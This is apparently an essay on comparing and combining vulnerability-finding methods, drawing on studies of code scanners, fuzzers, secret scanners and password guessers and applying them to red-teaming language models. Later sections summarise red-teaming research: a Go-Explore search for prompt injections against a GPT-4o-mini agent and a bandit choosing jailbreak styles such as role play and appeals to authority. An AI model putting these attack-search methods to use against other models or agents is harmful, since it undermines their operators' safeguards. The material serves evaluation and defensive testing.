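Snyk Code and Opus 5 overlap about as much as independent tools would, while the two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, overlap far more. A tester who already runs Opus 5 would find 16 more vulnerabilities by adding Snyk Code but only two more by adding Sonnet 5.

Snyk Code found 10 vulnerabilities that no other configuration found, while no AI configuration found any that the others all missed. But these counts understate what AI adds, because a vulnerability found by two similar AI configurations is not unique to either. As a group, the six AI configurations found 91 vulnerabilities, including 12 that Snyk Code missed, compared with the 10 that only Snyk Code found.

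Chance probably explains only a small part of these differences. Snyk Code returned identical findings in three runs. Each AI configuration ran only once, but a supplementary run was nearly a repeat of one of them. It used Opus 5 at medium effort without access to Snyk Code and found 81 vulnerabilities, while the medium-effort run with access found 80. These two runs differed on only five vulnerabilities, whereas Snyk Code and Opus 5 at xhigh effort differed on 28.

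Access to Snyk Code also added surprisingly little. The configuration with access had to run the analyser once and consider its results, but it reported none of the 16 vulnerabilities that Snyk Code found and Opus 5 missed at xhigh effort. Pooling two tools' findings can therefore give much better coverage than passing one tool's findings to the other.

### How instructions and matching rules change the overlap

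Snyk Code found 16 vulnerabilities that Opus 5 missed. Six were open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors elsewhere. Claude Code's built-in review instructions are to report open redirects only at extremely high confidence. The same rule applies to one other type of vulnerability, and a third type is excluded. Snyk Code found 18 of the list's 20 vulnerabilities of these three types, and Opus 5 found nine.

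Tal and colleagues then replaced the built-in review with a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities, keeping the model and effort the same. Opus 5 now found 16 of the 20. Over the 19 applications on which this run finished, it found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities. Snyk Code found 87, only five of which Opus 5 had missed. Much of the apparent difference between the static analyser and the AI model therefore came from the instructions. This result rests on one run, made about a month after the main ones.

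Opus 5 found 12 vulnerabilities that Snyk Code missed, seven of which involved more than one file. The 12 also included all three vulnerabilities that depended on which users may see or change which data.

The matching rule also affects the exclusive count. Sometimes one finding covers two listed vulnerabilities, for example when two inputs reach the same dangerous operation, but the main rule credits only one of them. If such a finding counts for both, AI configurations match five of the ten vulnerabilities that the main rule credits only to Snyk Code, and the best AI pair's total rises from 89 to 93. The total for all seven stays at 101.

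The requirement to report a location within two lines of the vulnerability reduced Codex Security's matches the most. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it identified the right file for 80 vulnerabilities but was credited with only 34, often because it gave the first line of a function instead of the dangerous line inside it. Widening the tolerance to ten lines adds 37 matches for this configuration and none for Snyk Code. Codex Security may therefore have found some vulnerabilities that were credited only to another tool, but reported their locations imprecisely.

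### Who made the list

Tal and colleagues built the reference list for VulnBench 2.0 from vulnerabilities in deliberately insecure demonstration programs and others they planted with an AI coding assistant. They confirmed each one with a working exploit but didn't record which ones they had planted. The first version used Snyk Code's own findings as its reference list.

The way the vulnerabilities were planted could favour either the models or Snyk Code. The assistant that planted them used Anthropic models and the same three GPT-5.6 models that were later tested, and a model may be better at detecting patterns it produced. Some of the prompts included examples from a Snyk vulnerability database, which could make the planted vulnerabilities easier for Snyk Code to detect. The prompts also included an instruction to keep vulnerabilities that Snyk Code missed. Excluding five applications that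 Snyk had used in product demonstrations changes the results little. Of the remaining 87 vulnerabilities, Snyk Code found 74, Opus 5 found 72, and together they found 83.

The list was also incomplete. The researchers reviewed 15 groups of findings that were not on it and confirmed seven new vulnerabilities by exploiting them in the running applications. Adding these would raise the number of vulnerabilities found only by the AI group from 12 to 19. But the review covered only findings that Snyk Code had not reported, so it could not have raised Snyk Code's own count. It also excluded findings reported by fewer than three configurations.

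### Leaked credentials

Gorijala's comparison of nine scanners on 194 leaked passwords and access keys illustrates a different pattern, in which one tool finds everything the others do. These are the largest combinations in its UpSet plot, which also includes Claude Opus 4.7:

| Found by | Credentials |
|---|---|
| SecretSifter and Claude only | 79 |
| SecretSifter, Claude and four other scanners | 28 |
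| None of them | 27 |
| Five of the ten tools | 22 |
| Claude only | 16 |
| All other combinations | 22 |

Claude helped build the list of credentials and was not one of the nine scanners. It extracted credentials from the applications' code, and an analyst then added ones it had missed. Gorijala reports that all nine scanners missed 27 credentials, but they also missed the 16 that only Claude found. Together, the nine scanners therefore found 151 credentials and missed 43. The published combined total of 167 includes Claude's 16.

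SecretSifter alone found all 151. In the pairwise comparisons, none of the other eight scanners found a credential that it missed, so running them alongside it would have added nothing. About 79 of its finds were exclusive among the nine. (The study's tables disagree slightly, and by one of them the number is at most 76.)

Gorijala developed the scanner SecretSifter. To reduce the conflict of interest, Claude worked without access to its rules or results, and four of the rival scanners received six extra search patterns for common types of credential. On a subset of 129 credentials, these patterns raised the share that TruffleHog found from 7.0% to 49.6%. With default settings, the same tools would have overlapped much less.

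The count of 27 credentials that no tool found is a rare measurement of what manual work adds. It depends on the analyst's judgement, because a second model, GPT-5.5, checked only the candidates that Claude had extracted. The analyst was adding to an existing list, so nobody knows how many of the other 167 credentials a person working alone would have found. All the applications belonged to one organisation, which relied heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and other organisations may leak other kinds of credential.

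### Compiler fuzzers

For programs without a list of known bugs, researchers can compare the distinct crashes each tool causes. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) tested fuzzers on compilers, which translate source code into a form that computers can run. FunFuzz and Fuzz4All use a language model to write test programs, while Kitten alters programs from an existing collection. A "warm-start" version of FunFuzz uses both its own programs and Kitten's collection.

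The researchers merged crashes with the same error message and the same trail of function calls, after removing details such as line numbers and memory addresses. Each fuzzer ran three times for 24 hours, and the counts pool the three runs:

| Distinct failures | Fuzz4All | Kitten | FunFuzz | FunFuzz, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC compiler | 5 | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| GCC, still present in the development version | 3 | 8 | 9 | 28 |
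| Clang compiler | 14 | 26 | 24 | 52 |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report that a substantial share of the 14 failures FunFuzz found in GCC did not appear in Fuzz4All's or Kitten's runs, while few failures were exclusive to Fuzz4All. Each tool's total would not be enough to show this, because Fuzz4All and Kitten together could have found all 14 of FunFuzz's failures.

The warm-start version found at least six GCC failures that the other three missed, since it found 34 and they found at most 28 distinct failures between them (5 + 9 + 14). At least 11 of the 34 appeared in neither Kitten's runs nor those of ordinary FunFuzz. A system that combines two methods can therefore find failures that neither found when run separately. But the warm-start version tested nearly twice as many programs as ordinary FunFuzz, so some of the 11 may be due to the extra attempts.

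FunFuzz and its warm-start version were still finding new GCC failures late in the 24-hour run. Fuzz4All levelled off earlier, and Kitten slowed towards the end. A shorter run would probably have left FunFuzz with fewer failures that no other tool found.

Each fuzzer ran for 24 hours, but Kitten tested 857,567 C programs in that time, while FunFuzz tested 252,283 and Fuzz4All 238,222. The published counts also pool the three runs, so the overlap between fuzzers can't be compared with the overlap between repeat runs of the same fuzzer. Some findings that appear unique to one fuzzer may therefore be due to luck.

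The choice of target version also affects the comparison. On GCC, FunFuzz found 14 failures and Kitten found 9, but only 9 of FunFuzz's and 8 of Kitten's are still present in the development version. On Clang, Kitten found slightly more failures than FunFuzz.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched for 63 planted vulnerabilities. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the 63 and repaired 43.

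*SoK*, a 2026 review of the competition, compares these results with ordinary fuzzing. Its researchers ran a standard fuzzer three times and counted every planted vulnerability that it found at least once. The fuzzer found 34, and the teams found 22 that it missed. Together with DARPA's total, these figures give the full overlap:

| | Fuzzer found | Fuzzer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one team found | 32 | 22 | 54 |
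| No team found | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 29 | 63 |

The fuzzer had some advantages. The researchers ran it only on parts of the programs they knew contained vulnerabilities, and it didn't have to manage dozens of projects at once. It found 30 of 40 vulnerabilities in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs.

Of the 22 vulnerabilities that only the teams found, 15 were in challenges that gave the systems a recent code change to check. *SoK* attributes this success mainly to language models, which could read the change and write an input to exploit it. They could also produce inputs in complicated formats that random alterations rarely get right.

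Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of these 22 vulnerabilities. The best system missed at least six that other teams found.

The teams' individual results are weaker evidence about their techniques, because several systems broke down. One project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the collapse of two systems that had been competitive until then. If only one team found a vulnerability, the others may never have had the chance to look for it.

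*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds that the competition scored whole systems and gave no way to credit individual techniques. A team might combine fuzzing, static analysis and several language models, and its total doesn't show which of these found which vulnerabilities. The paper's software lets researchers run different systems on the same program with set limits on computing and language-model spending, which would allow a fairer comparison.

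Merging duplicate findings was difficult even when the vulnerabilities were planted. The program shadowsocks had five in one function that differed only by line number. Some teams' systems treated them as duplicates, as would FunFuzz's rule, which ignores line numbers. Some systems also produced a single repair that fixed all five. If two teams each found a different one of the five, they would have no overlap when counted by line and complete overlap when counted by function.

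The teams also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK* reports 25. Without a complete list of such vulnerabilities, nobody can say what share the teams missed.

### What carries over to language models

Red-teamers can copy some of these practices, such as reviewing findings not on the list and rescoring saved results under different rules. Tal and colleagues rescored theirs under 20 alternatives. Snyk Code and Opus 5 took the top two places every time, but the order of the configurations below them changed. Red-teamers could vary the judge or the merging rule in the same way without running new attacks.

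Randomness is a bigger problem in red teaming language models than in testing ordinary programs, because a model often answers the same prompt differently. An input that crashes an ordinary program usually does so again. One exception in the AI Cyber Challenge was a bug that appeared only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems checked only once and discarded a genuine finding.

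People can also disagree about whether a language model has failed. Software testers have some of the same disputes. In Gorijala's study, GPT-5.5 accepted only 207 of the 247 strings that Claude had labelled as secret credentials. A tester with permission can settle such a dispute by trying the credential, but no comparable test determines whether a vague answer about explosives is harmful.

The link between a failure and its repair is the hardest thing to transfer from software to red-teaming. Four teams in the AI Cyber Challenge treated several crashing inputs as one vulnerability if a single change to the code stopped all the crashes. Even in software this can mislead, because a repair may hide the crash without removing its cause. *SoK* tested repairs written by two AI systems and found that between 38% and 46% of those that passed the automatic checks were wrong on closer inspection.

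Developers can't fix a language model by repairing a faulty line, so they usually retrain it or add a filter. Either can change its answers to many unrelated prompts, so two failures that disappear together may have different causes. Agents are a partial exception, because testers can change their instructions, tools and permissions one at a time. For example, replacing Claude Code's review instructions while keeping the same model showed which vulnerabilities it had missed because of the instructions. Red-teamers could use the same approach to check whether two attacks on an agent depend on the same part.

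## Whether combining methods beats running one for longer

A portfolio never finds fewer failures than its best member, because the union contains everything that member found. A fair test therefore compares the portfolio with a single method run at the same total cost. In the worked example, methods A, B and C together found nine failures and A alone found six, but this comparison isn't fair because the three methods used 3,000 queries in total and A used 1,000.

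The recorded discovery times show how a portfolio would do if it had only 1,000 queries in total:

| Division of 1,000 queries | Failures found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | f1 to f6 | 6 |
| A and C, 500 each | f1 to f5, f8 | 6 |
| A and B, 500 each | f1 to f5 | 5 |
| B and C, 500 each | f1 to f4, f8 | 5 |
| All three, 333 each | f1 to f4 | 4 |

No way of dividing 1,000 queries among the methods finds more than six failures, even if the testers know every discovery time in advance. On the recorded times, finding seven takes at least 1,050 queries, with 700 for B, 350 for C and none for A, the method that finds the most failures on its own.

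Testers can use extra budget on a single method by running it for longer or by restarting it several times, and a portfolio should beat both. The two options are equivalent for a method that ignores its earlier results, such as Best-of-N. An adaptive method may do better in one long run, as the results for PAIR's templates suggested, or it may get stuck on an early approach, in which case restarting works better.

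### When a second method beats a repeat

Suppose that a run of method A misses failure *i* with probability *u*ᵢ, and that a run of method B at the same cost misses it with probability *v*ᵢ. If the runs don't influence each other, one run of each method misses the failure with probability *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and two runs of A miss it with probability *u*ᵢ². Averaging over all the target's failures gives the share that each pair of runs misses:

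- One run of A and one of B miss (average of *u*) × (average of *v*) + the covariance of *u* and *v*.
- Two runs of A miss (average of *u*)² + the variance of *u*.

Two runs of A do no better on average than the product of their miss rates predicts, because the variance in A's chance of missing each failure can't be negative. They do worse whenever A finds some failures more easily than others. Two different methods can beat the product of their miss rates if each tends to find what the other misses, since the covariance between their chances of missing each failure is then negative. Littlewood, Popov, Strigini and Shryane (2000) made this argument for techniques that find software faults, showing that the gain from combining them depends on how their chances of missing each fault vary together.

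For example, suppose a target has 50 failures of type I and 50 of type II. A run of A finds 80% of type I and 20% of type II, or 50 failures on average. The value of a second run depends on where its successes fall:

| Second run | Finds alone | Found by both runs together | Added to A's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| A method that finds half of each type | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| A method that finds 20% of type I and 80% of type II | 50 | 84 | 34 |
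| A method that finds half of type II and none of type I | 25 | 70 | 20 |
| A method that finds half of type I and none of type II | 25 | 55 | 5 |

A red-teaming method that finds half as many failures as method A can still add more new failures than a second run of A if it finds the type that A usually misses.

A mixed pair also finds, on average, at least as many failures as the midpoint between two runs of A and two runs of B. This is because (*u* − *v*)² is never negative, so *uv* is never larger than the average of *u*² and *v*². Mixing therefore does at least as well on average when the two repeated pairs are equally good, but repeating A may still find more failures if A is much better. In the last row, two runs of A find 66 failures and two runs of the weak method would find 37.5, so the midpoint is about 52. The mixed pair finds 55.

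### What it costs to split a budget

Adding a method to a portfolio leaves fewer queries for the others. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a developer who uses one discovery method per round. The chance of finding a given attack in a round is at least the average of the methods' chances of finding it, weighted by each method's share of the rounds. If half the rounds go to a method that can't find the attack, the chance per round falls by half.

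The loss matters most when the budget is small. Suppose A can find ten failures, each with a hit rate of 0.01, and B can find three others with the same hit rate. The expected numbers of failures are:

| Total queries | A alone | A and B, half each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 240 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 12.9 |

At 100 queries, A still has many failures left to find, so a query given to B finds fewer new failures than it would if given to A, and running A alone beats the portfolio. By 1,000 queries, A has found nearly everything it can, so the portfolio does better. Because the better option depends on the total budget, testers should plot the results of both against it.

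### A second reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes an equal-effort comparison for models that review finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and GPT-5.4 then reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions with the same instructions.

Claude's review found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. They shared 35, so together they found 85, with a Jaccard index of 35/85, or 41.2%. The comparison with two reviews by the same model gives:

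| Two reviews by | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

The last two rows omit one piece because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it. The mixed pair beat two Claude reviews by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). It beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points (−2.1 to 10.3), so the true difference could be zero. GPT-5.4 was clearly a better choice than Claude for the second review, but that may be because it found more errors in general. The experiment can't separate this from the benefit of using a different model.

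Song explicitly declines to claim synergy, which would mean finding more errors than two independent reviewers would. Independent reviewers with these totals would share about 24 errors (56 × 64 / 150) and find about 96 between them. The actual reviewers had more errors in common, so they found fewer in total.

Comparisons between repeat runs of the same model suggest that the models differ somewhat in what they find. The Jaccard index between two Claude reviews averaged 52.2%. In a version of the experiment where GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, the index averaged 59.3% between two GPT-5.4 reviews and 46.1% between a GPT-5.4 review and a Claude review. Part of the gap between same-model and cross-model overlap may come from differences in how many errors each review found.

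The headline figures of 85 and 64 errors also both include Claude's best review, which found 56 errors. Its other two reviews found 37 and 29. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The share of errors that either kind of pair finds is therefore uncertain, but mixed pairs lead by 14 to 15 points at both ends of the ranges.

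Three other features of the experiment affect how far the result extends:

- An automated matcher decided which errors each review had found, partly by comparing keywords with a Korean answer key. In the run behind the headline figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted Claude's finds.
- The comparison equalises the number of reviews, not their cost. Song has no token counts for Claude or GPT-5.4.
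- Song repeated the analysis on published data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which models check other models' answers for errors. The mixed pair led by only 0.5 points there, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The models were older and the task was different, so this neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer required 50% more reviews but found only two more errors, raising the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

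### Pooling results and sharing inputs

The portfolios considered so far pool their findings after every method has finished. Methods can also share material while they run, so that one can continue from a point another has reached.

*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between pooling fuzzers' results and letting them share inputs. Its example is a small program that takes two pieces of text and crashes if one is "Magic Str" and the other is "Magic Num", in either order. One fuzzer is good at producing the first phrase and another is good at producing the second. Each fuzzer alone covers one of the program's four paths. Pooling their results covers two paths but finds neither crash, because no single input contains both phrases. If the fuzzers share inputs, each can start from the other's phrase and add its own, and together they cover all four paths and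 find both crashes.

EnFuzz runs several different fuzzers at once. Every two minutes, it takes the inputs that reached new code or caused new crashes and shares them with the fuzzers that had not yet produced them. In the main experiment, it combined AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer and Radamsa on 24 real programs for 24 hours, using four processor cores. Each single fuzzer also had four cores for 24 hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. This is close to a fair test, because running four copies of one fuzzer amounts to repeating that fuzzer with the same total computing time as the combination.

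EnFuzz found 66.7% more distinct bugs than libFuzzer, the best single fuzzer, and 76.4% more than AFL. These percentages are consistent with totals of 60 bugs for EnFuzz, 36 for libFuzzer and 34 for AFL.

Copies of a single fuzzer can also exchange inputs. AFL's parallel mode, for example, regularly checks for inputs that other copies have found. The comparison therefore mainly shows that four different fuzzers do better than four similar ones when both groups share inputs. To measure how much sharing contributes, testers need a third arm that runs the four different fuzzers on the same machines without sharing inputs. The gain from pooling is this arm's improvement over the best single fuzzer, and the gain from sharing is the further improvement when sharing is switched on.

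The gain also depends on the target, and is small when one method already finds nearly all the bugs. On LAVA-M, a set of four small programs with planted bugs, a version of EnFuzz that included the fuzzer QSYM found 1,178 bugs. QSYM alone found 1,170 with the same resources, while AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz found between 6 and 14 each.

How well a method does alone may not predict how well several copies of it do together. Among the AFL-based fuzzers, AFLFast covered the most paths in total on one core and the fewest on four. Chen and colleagues explain that AFLFast uses statistics to decide how often to alter each input, and its copies don't share those statistics. Researchers should therefore measure repeated runs of the best single method rather than extrapolate from one run.

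Red-teaming methods could share in a similar way, with one method using another's partial successes as starting prompts. This wouldn't necessarily help, since giving Claude access to Snyk Code's findings in VulnBench 2.0 added much less than pooling the two tools' results.

### Combining ideas inside one method

Merging several techniques into a single search is different from running them side by side. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted the Go-Explore algorithm to find prompt injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Go-Explore saves the situations it reaches and returns to promising ones. The researchers tried three changes: distinguishing situations more finely, giving bonus points for behaviour that resembles a real attack, and using prompts aimed at particular dangerous actions.

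The original search produced 2 findings. With the targeted prompts alone it produced 13, and with the bonuses alone it produced 18. With all three changes it produced none, and the agent never called a tool. Only one of these findings was a verified attack, in which malicious text led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. It came from the search with the targeted prompts alone.

This result is not evidence against portfolios, because the changes interfered with each other by controlling the same search. Running the versions separately and pooling the results would have kept the verified attack. The counts are also tiny, and each comes from one run with the same random seed. When Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search with five seeds each, the number of findings ranged from 0 to 16. Zero is within that range, although the absence of tool calls suggests that the combined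 version broke down.

The study also includes a small test at equal total running time. Three agents with different settings searched for 60 seconds each and found two verified attacks of different types, while one simple agent that searched for 180 seconds found none. But both attacks came from the same 60-second agent, so the agents didn't complement each other in this run. A tester who happened to run only that agent would have found the same attacks in a third of the time.

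The researchers then ran up to 100 agents with different seeds. Without a filter to block suspicious prompts, the number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents, while the number of verified attacks kept rising, from 10 to 54. Each agent had 60 seconds, so larger groups had more total time, but past 20 agents the extra time produced only more examples of types already found.

### Choosing a portfolio one method at a time

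Ten candidate methods can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the number of groups grows quickly with more candidates. Greedy selection avoids checking them all by starting with the method that finds the most failures, then repeatedly adding whichever method finds the most new ones.

With 1,000 queries per method, the worked example gives the order A, C, B. Method A finds six failures. C would add two (f8 and f9) and B would add one (f7), so C joins next, and B joins last. (Shapley credit would not have settled the choice between B and C, because it gives them equal scores.)

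Greedy selection always covers at least about 63% as many failures as the best group of the same size. Suppose the best group of *k* methods covers *M* failures, and greedy selection has covered *G* so far. The methods in the best group could together add at least the missing *M* − *G*, so at least one of them must add at least 1/*k* of that gap. Greedy selection picks a method that adds at least as much, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of *M*. This limit is 25% for two methods and 30% for three, and it rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as *k* grows.

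Greedy selection can still miss the best group of methods. Suppose method X finds failures 1 to 6, Y finds 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and Z finds 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Greedy selection takes X first because it finds the most failures, and adding either Y or Z brings the total to eight. Y and Z together find all ten.

The guarantee applies when every method costs the same. If costs differ, testers can rank methods by new failures per dollar, but this rule can fail badly. Suppose testers have $100, and one method finds one failure for $1 while another finds 50 for $100. Under the rule, they would choose the first method, and after paying for it they could no longer afford the second.

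### When a weaker method adds more

Research on guessing passwords provides unusually clean data on this choice, because a guess is either right or wrong. Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, trained several guessing tools on leaked passwords and tested them on a set from LinkedIn that they had kept out of the training. Every combination began by trying the leaked passwords themselves. Adding PCFG, a tool that learns common password structures, brought the share of LinkedIn passwords guessed to 61.2%. The table shows what a further tool would add to this combination:

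| Further tool | Share guessed alone | Percentage points added | Time to generate 300 million guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEN | 35.6% | 1.7 | 7 minutes |
| John the Ripper (JtR) | 37.0% | 3.9 | 33 seconds |
| Semantic guesser (Sem) | 55.2% | 2.7 | 56 minutes |
| Neural network | 63.1% | 5.9 | 19.7 hours |

JtR is much weaker than Sem on its own, but it added more. Its successful guesses had a Jaccard index of 0.675 with PCFG's, compared with 0.902 for Sem's, so fewer of them were repeats. The index counts each password as often as it appears in the data. A weak tool that makes different guesses does not necessarily add much, since OMEN is about as weak as JtR and added the least. The neural network is the strongest tool and added the most.

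These gains don't come from an equal-effort test, because each added tool brought up to two billion more guesses. The researchers stopped every tool at two billion, so there is no result for PCFG with four billion. The running times allow a better comparison. The leaked passwords, PCFG and JtR together guessed 65.0% in less than eight hours, while the leaked passwords and the neural network took more than two weeks to guess 64.9%.

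On the published results, greedy selection picks the neural network first, then PCFG, Sem and JtR. The running totals are 64.9%, 67.1%, 67.9% and 68.6%, each the best of any tested combination of that size. A tester with only eight hours couldn't use this order, though, because the neural network alone would exceed the time limit.

### Choosing and testing on separate data

A portfolio will look better on the data testers used to choose it than on new data. Suppose testers try ten methods on 100 items, and each method has a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, just by luck. Ten methods can form 45 pairs or 120 groups of three, so testers who choose among combinations have even more chances of picking a lucky result.

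With a fixed list of items, testers can choose the portfolio's methods on one half and measure the portfolio on the other. They should also choose the best single method on the first half, because choosing it on the items used for measurement would tend to inflate its score. For an open-ended search, they can choose methods from one set of runs and evaluate them on new runs. New runs against the same target test whether the chosen methods did well by chance, and runs against another model test whether they also do well there.

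Parish and colleagues partly followed this approach. They measured how similar the tools were on six other password sets before testing combinations on the LinkedIn data. But their recommended order for running the tools comes from the LinkedIn results, so confirming it would require another dataset.

### Moving the budget during a test

Testers can shift their budget toward whichever methods are working as they go, instead of fixing each method's share in advance. They then have to balance using the method with the best record against trying the others often enough to learn whether they are better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

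Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, apply this to ten styles of attack, such as slang, role play and appeals to authority. They trained a separate attacker for each style. During the test, their system chooses among these attackers according to how the target has responded. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the effect on the success rate of a single attempt was:

| Attacker | Styles chosen at random | Styles chosen by the bandit |
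|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With special training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Variety fell at the same time, from 0.98 to about 0.66 in both rows, on a scale where 0 means using only one of the ten styles and 1 means using all ten equally. In a related test with ten attempts per request, one version of the bandit used hypothetical scenarios for 76% of its attempts on this target. The study measures success rates, not distinct failures, so it can't show whether the loss of variety led the bandit to miss any weaknesses.

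A bandit that explores more can do better when it has several attempts per request. Against GPT-4o, a version that mostly repeats the most successful style succeeded on 36.6% of requests at the first attempt and 85.6% within ten. A version that favours less-tried styles succeeded on 29.8% at the first attempt but 93.3% within ten. This pattern did not hold for every target. Ziakas and colleagues caution that a small budget may run out before the bandit has identified the best style.

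*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses a bandit to choose which scenarios to test. The data were 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Each scenario had a fixed impact score from 1, for a request that only looks up information, to 5, for an action that can't be undone.

Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. At each step, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact, and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios with few runs have wide distributions, so the method sometimes draws high values for them and runs them again. The full version also predicts failure rates from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment.

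The researchers replayed the recorded runs and added up the impact scores of all failures found. The table gives the results as a share of the maximum possible at each budget:

| Runs | Uniform allocation | Simple rule (impact × observed failure rate) | Full Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

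The advantage over uniform allocation shrinks from 61 points to about 19 as the budget approaches the number of recorded runs. At 50 runs, a simple rule gets most of the benefit by usually picking the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate.

This score counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario. Based on the published costs and failures per dollar, the adaptive method found about 44 failures in 50 runs and uniform allocation about 22. But uniform allocation ran each of 50 scenarios once, so its failures all came from different scenarios, while the adaptive method's may include many repeats. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. Someone who wants a wide range of failures could reasonably prefer uniform allocation at this budget.

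For union coverage, a bandit should earn a reward only for a failure that no method in the portfolio has found before. The Good-Turing estimate extends to this case. The chance that A's next query reveals a failure new to the whole portfolio is roughly the number of failures that A has hit exactly once and no other method has hit, divided by the number of queries A has made. If A has three such failures after 1,000 queries and C has four after 500, the chances are 0.3% and 0.8%, so the next batch should go to C. But if each query costs three times as much with C, A can be expected to find slightly more new failures for the same money. As before, the estimate is reliable only for searches that don't adapt.

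The portfolio should also keep giving every method some of the budget. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testers will eventually find an attack if their chances of finding it in successive rounds add up to infinity, assuming that repairs work and last. Suppose only one method can find the attack. If its share of the budget falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the testers eventually find it. If its share halves every round, the sum stays finite and they may never find it.

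Adaptive allocation makes overlap harder to measure because it gives the methods unequal budgets. Testers who want to measure overlap and also use a bandit can first give every method an equal budget, record the overlap, and then let the bandit allocate the remaining budget.

### What a report needs to record

Other researchers can't repeat an overlap analysis from the totals alone. Song offers the set of errors from each session on request, so others can recalculate every union and Jaccard index. But the token counts are missing, so no one can redo the comparison with equal token use.

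Studies should also record failed runs. Song excluded 14 sessions that crashed or returned unreadable output, eight of them from one configuration of Gemini 2.5 Flash. That configuration's average F1 score is 27.0% without the failed sessions and 24.6% if they count as reviews that found nothing. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

A report that contains the following fields would support all the calculations described so far:

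| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Target version, system prompt, temperature, tools and the dates of every run | Checking that all methods faced the same target |
| Each method's version, attacking model, instructions, settings and human operators | Running the method again |
| Queries, tokens, money and time for every run, including training, failed runs and manual checks | Comparing methods at equal cost in any unit |
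| Number of runs, random seeds, and the reason any run stopped early | Repeat-run controls and survival curves |
| A log of every query and finding, with the method, run and position in the run | Discovery curves, time-to-discovery and comparisons at smaller budgets |
| The judge, its threshold, and the results of reruns and human checks | Estimating false positives and missed failures |
| The merging rule and the failure assigned to each finding | Recounting at a finer or coarser level |
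| A table of failures by method and run, including any listed items that every method missed | Exclusive counts, unions, Jaccard indices and Shapley values |
| Severity weights and the date on which the testers fixed them | Checking weighted results |
| Every method and combination tried, and the data used to choose among them | Detecting results that owe their size to selection |

Testers can publish these fields without publishing the attacks by replacing each prompt and output with a code and describing each failure in general terms. Readers can then recalculate the overlap, but only someone with access to the original material can check whether the judge and the merging rule were right.
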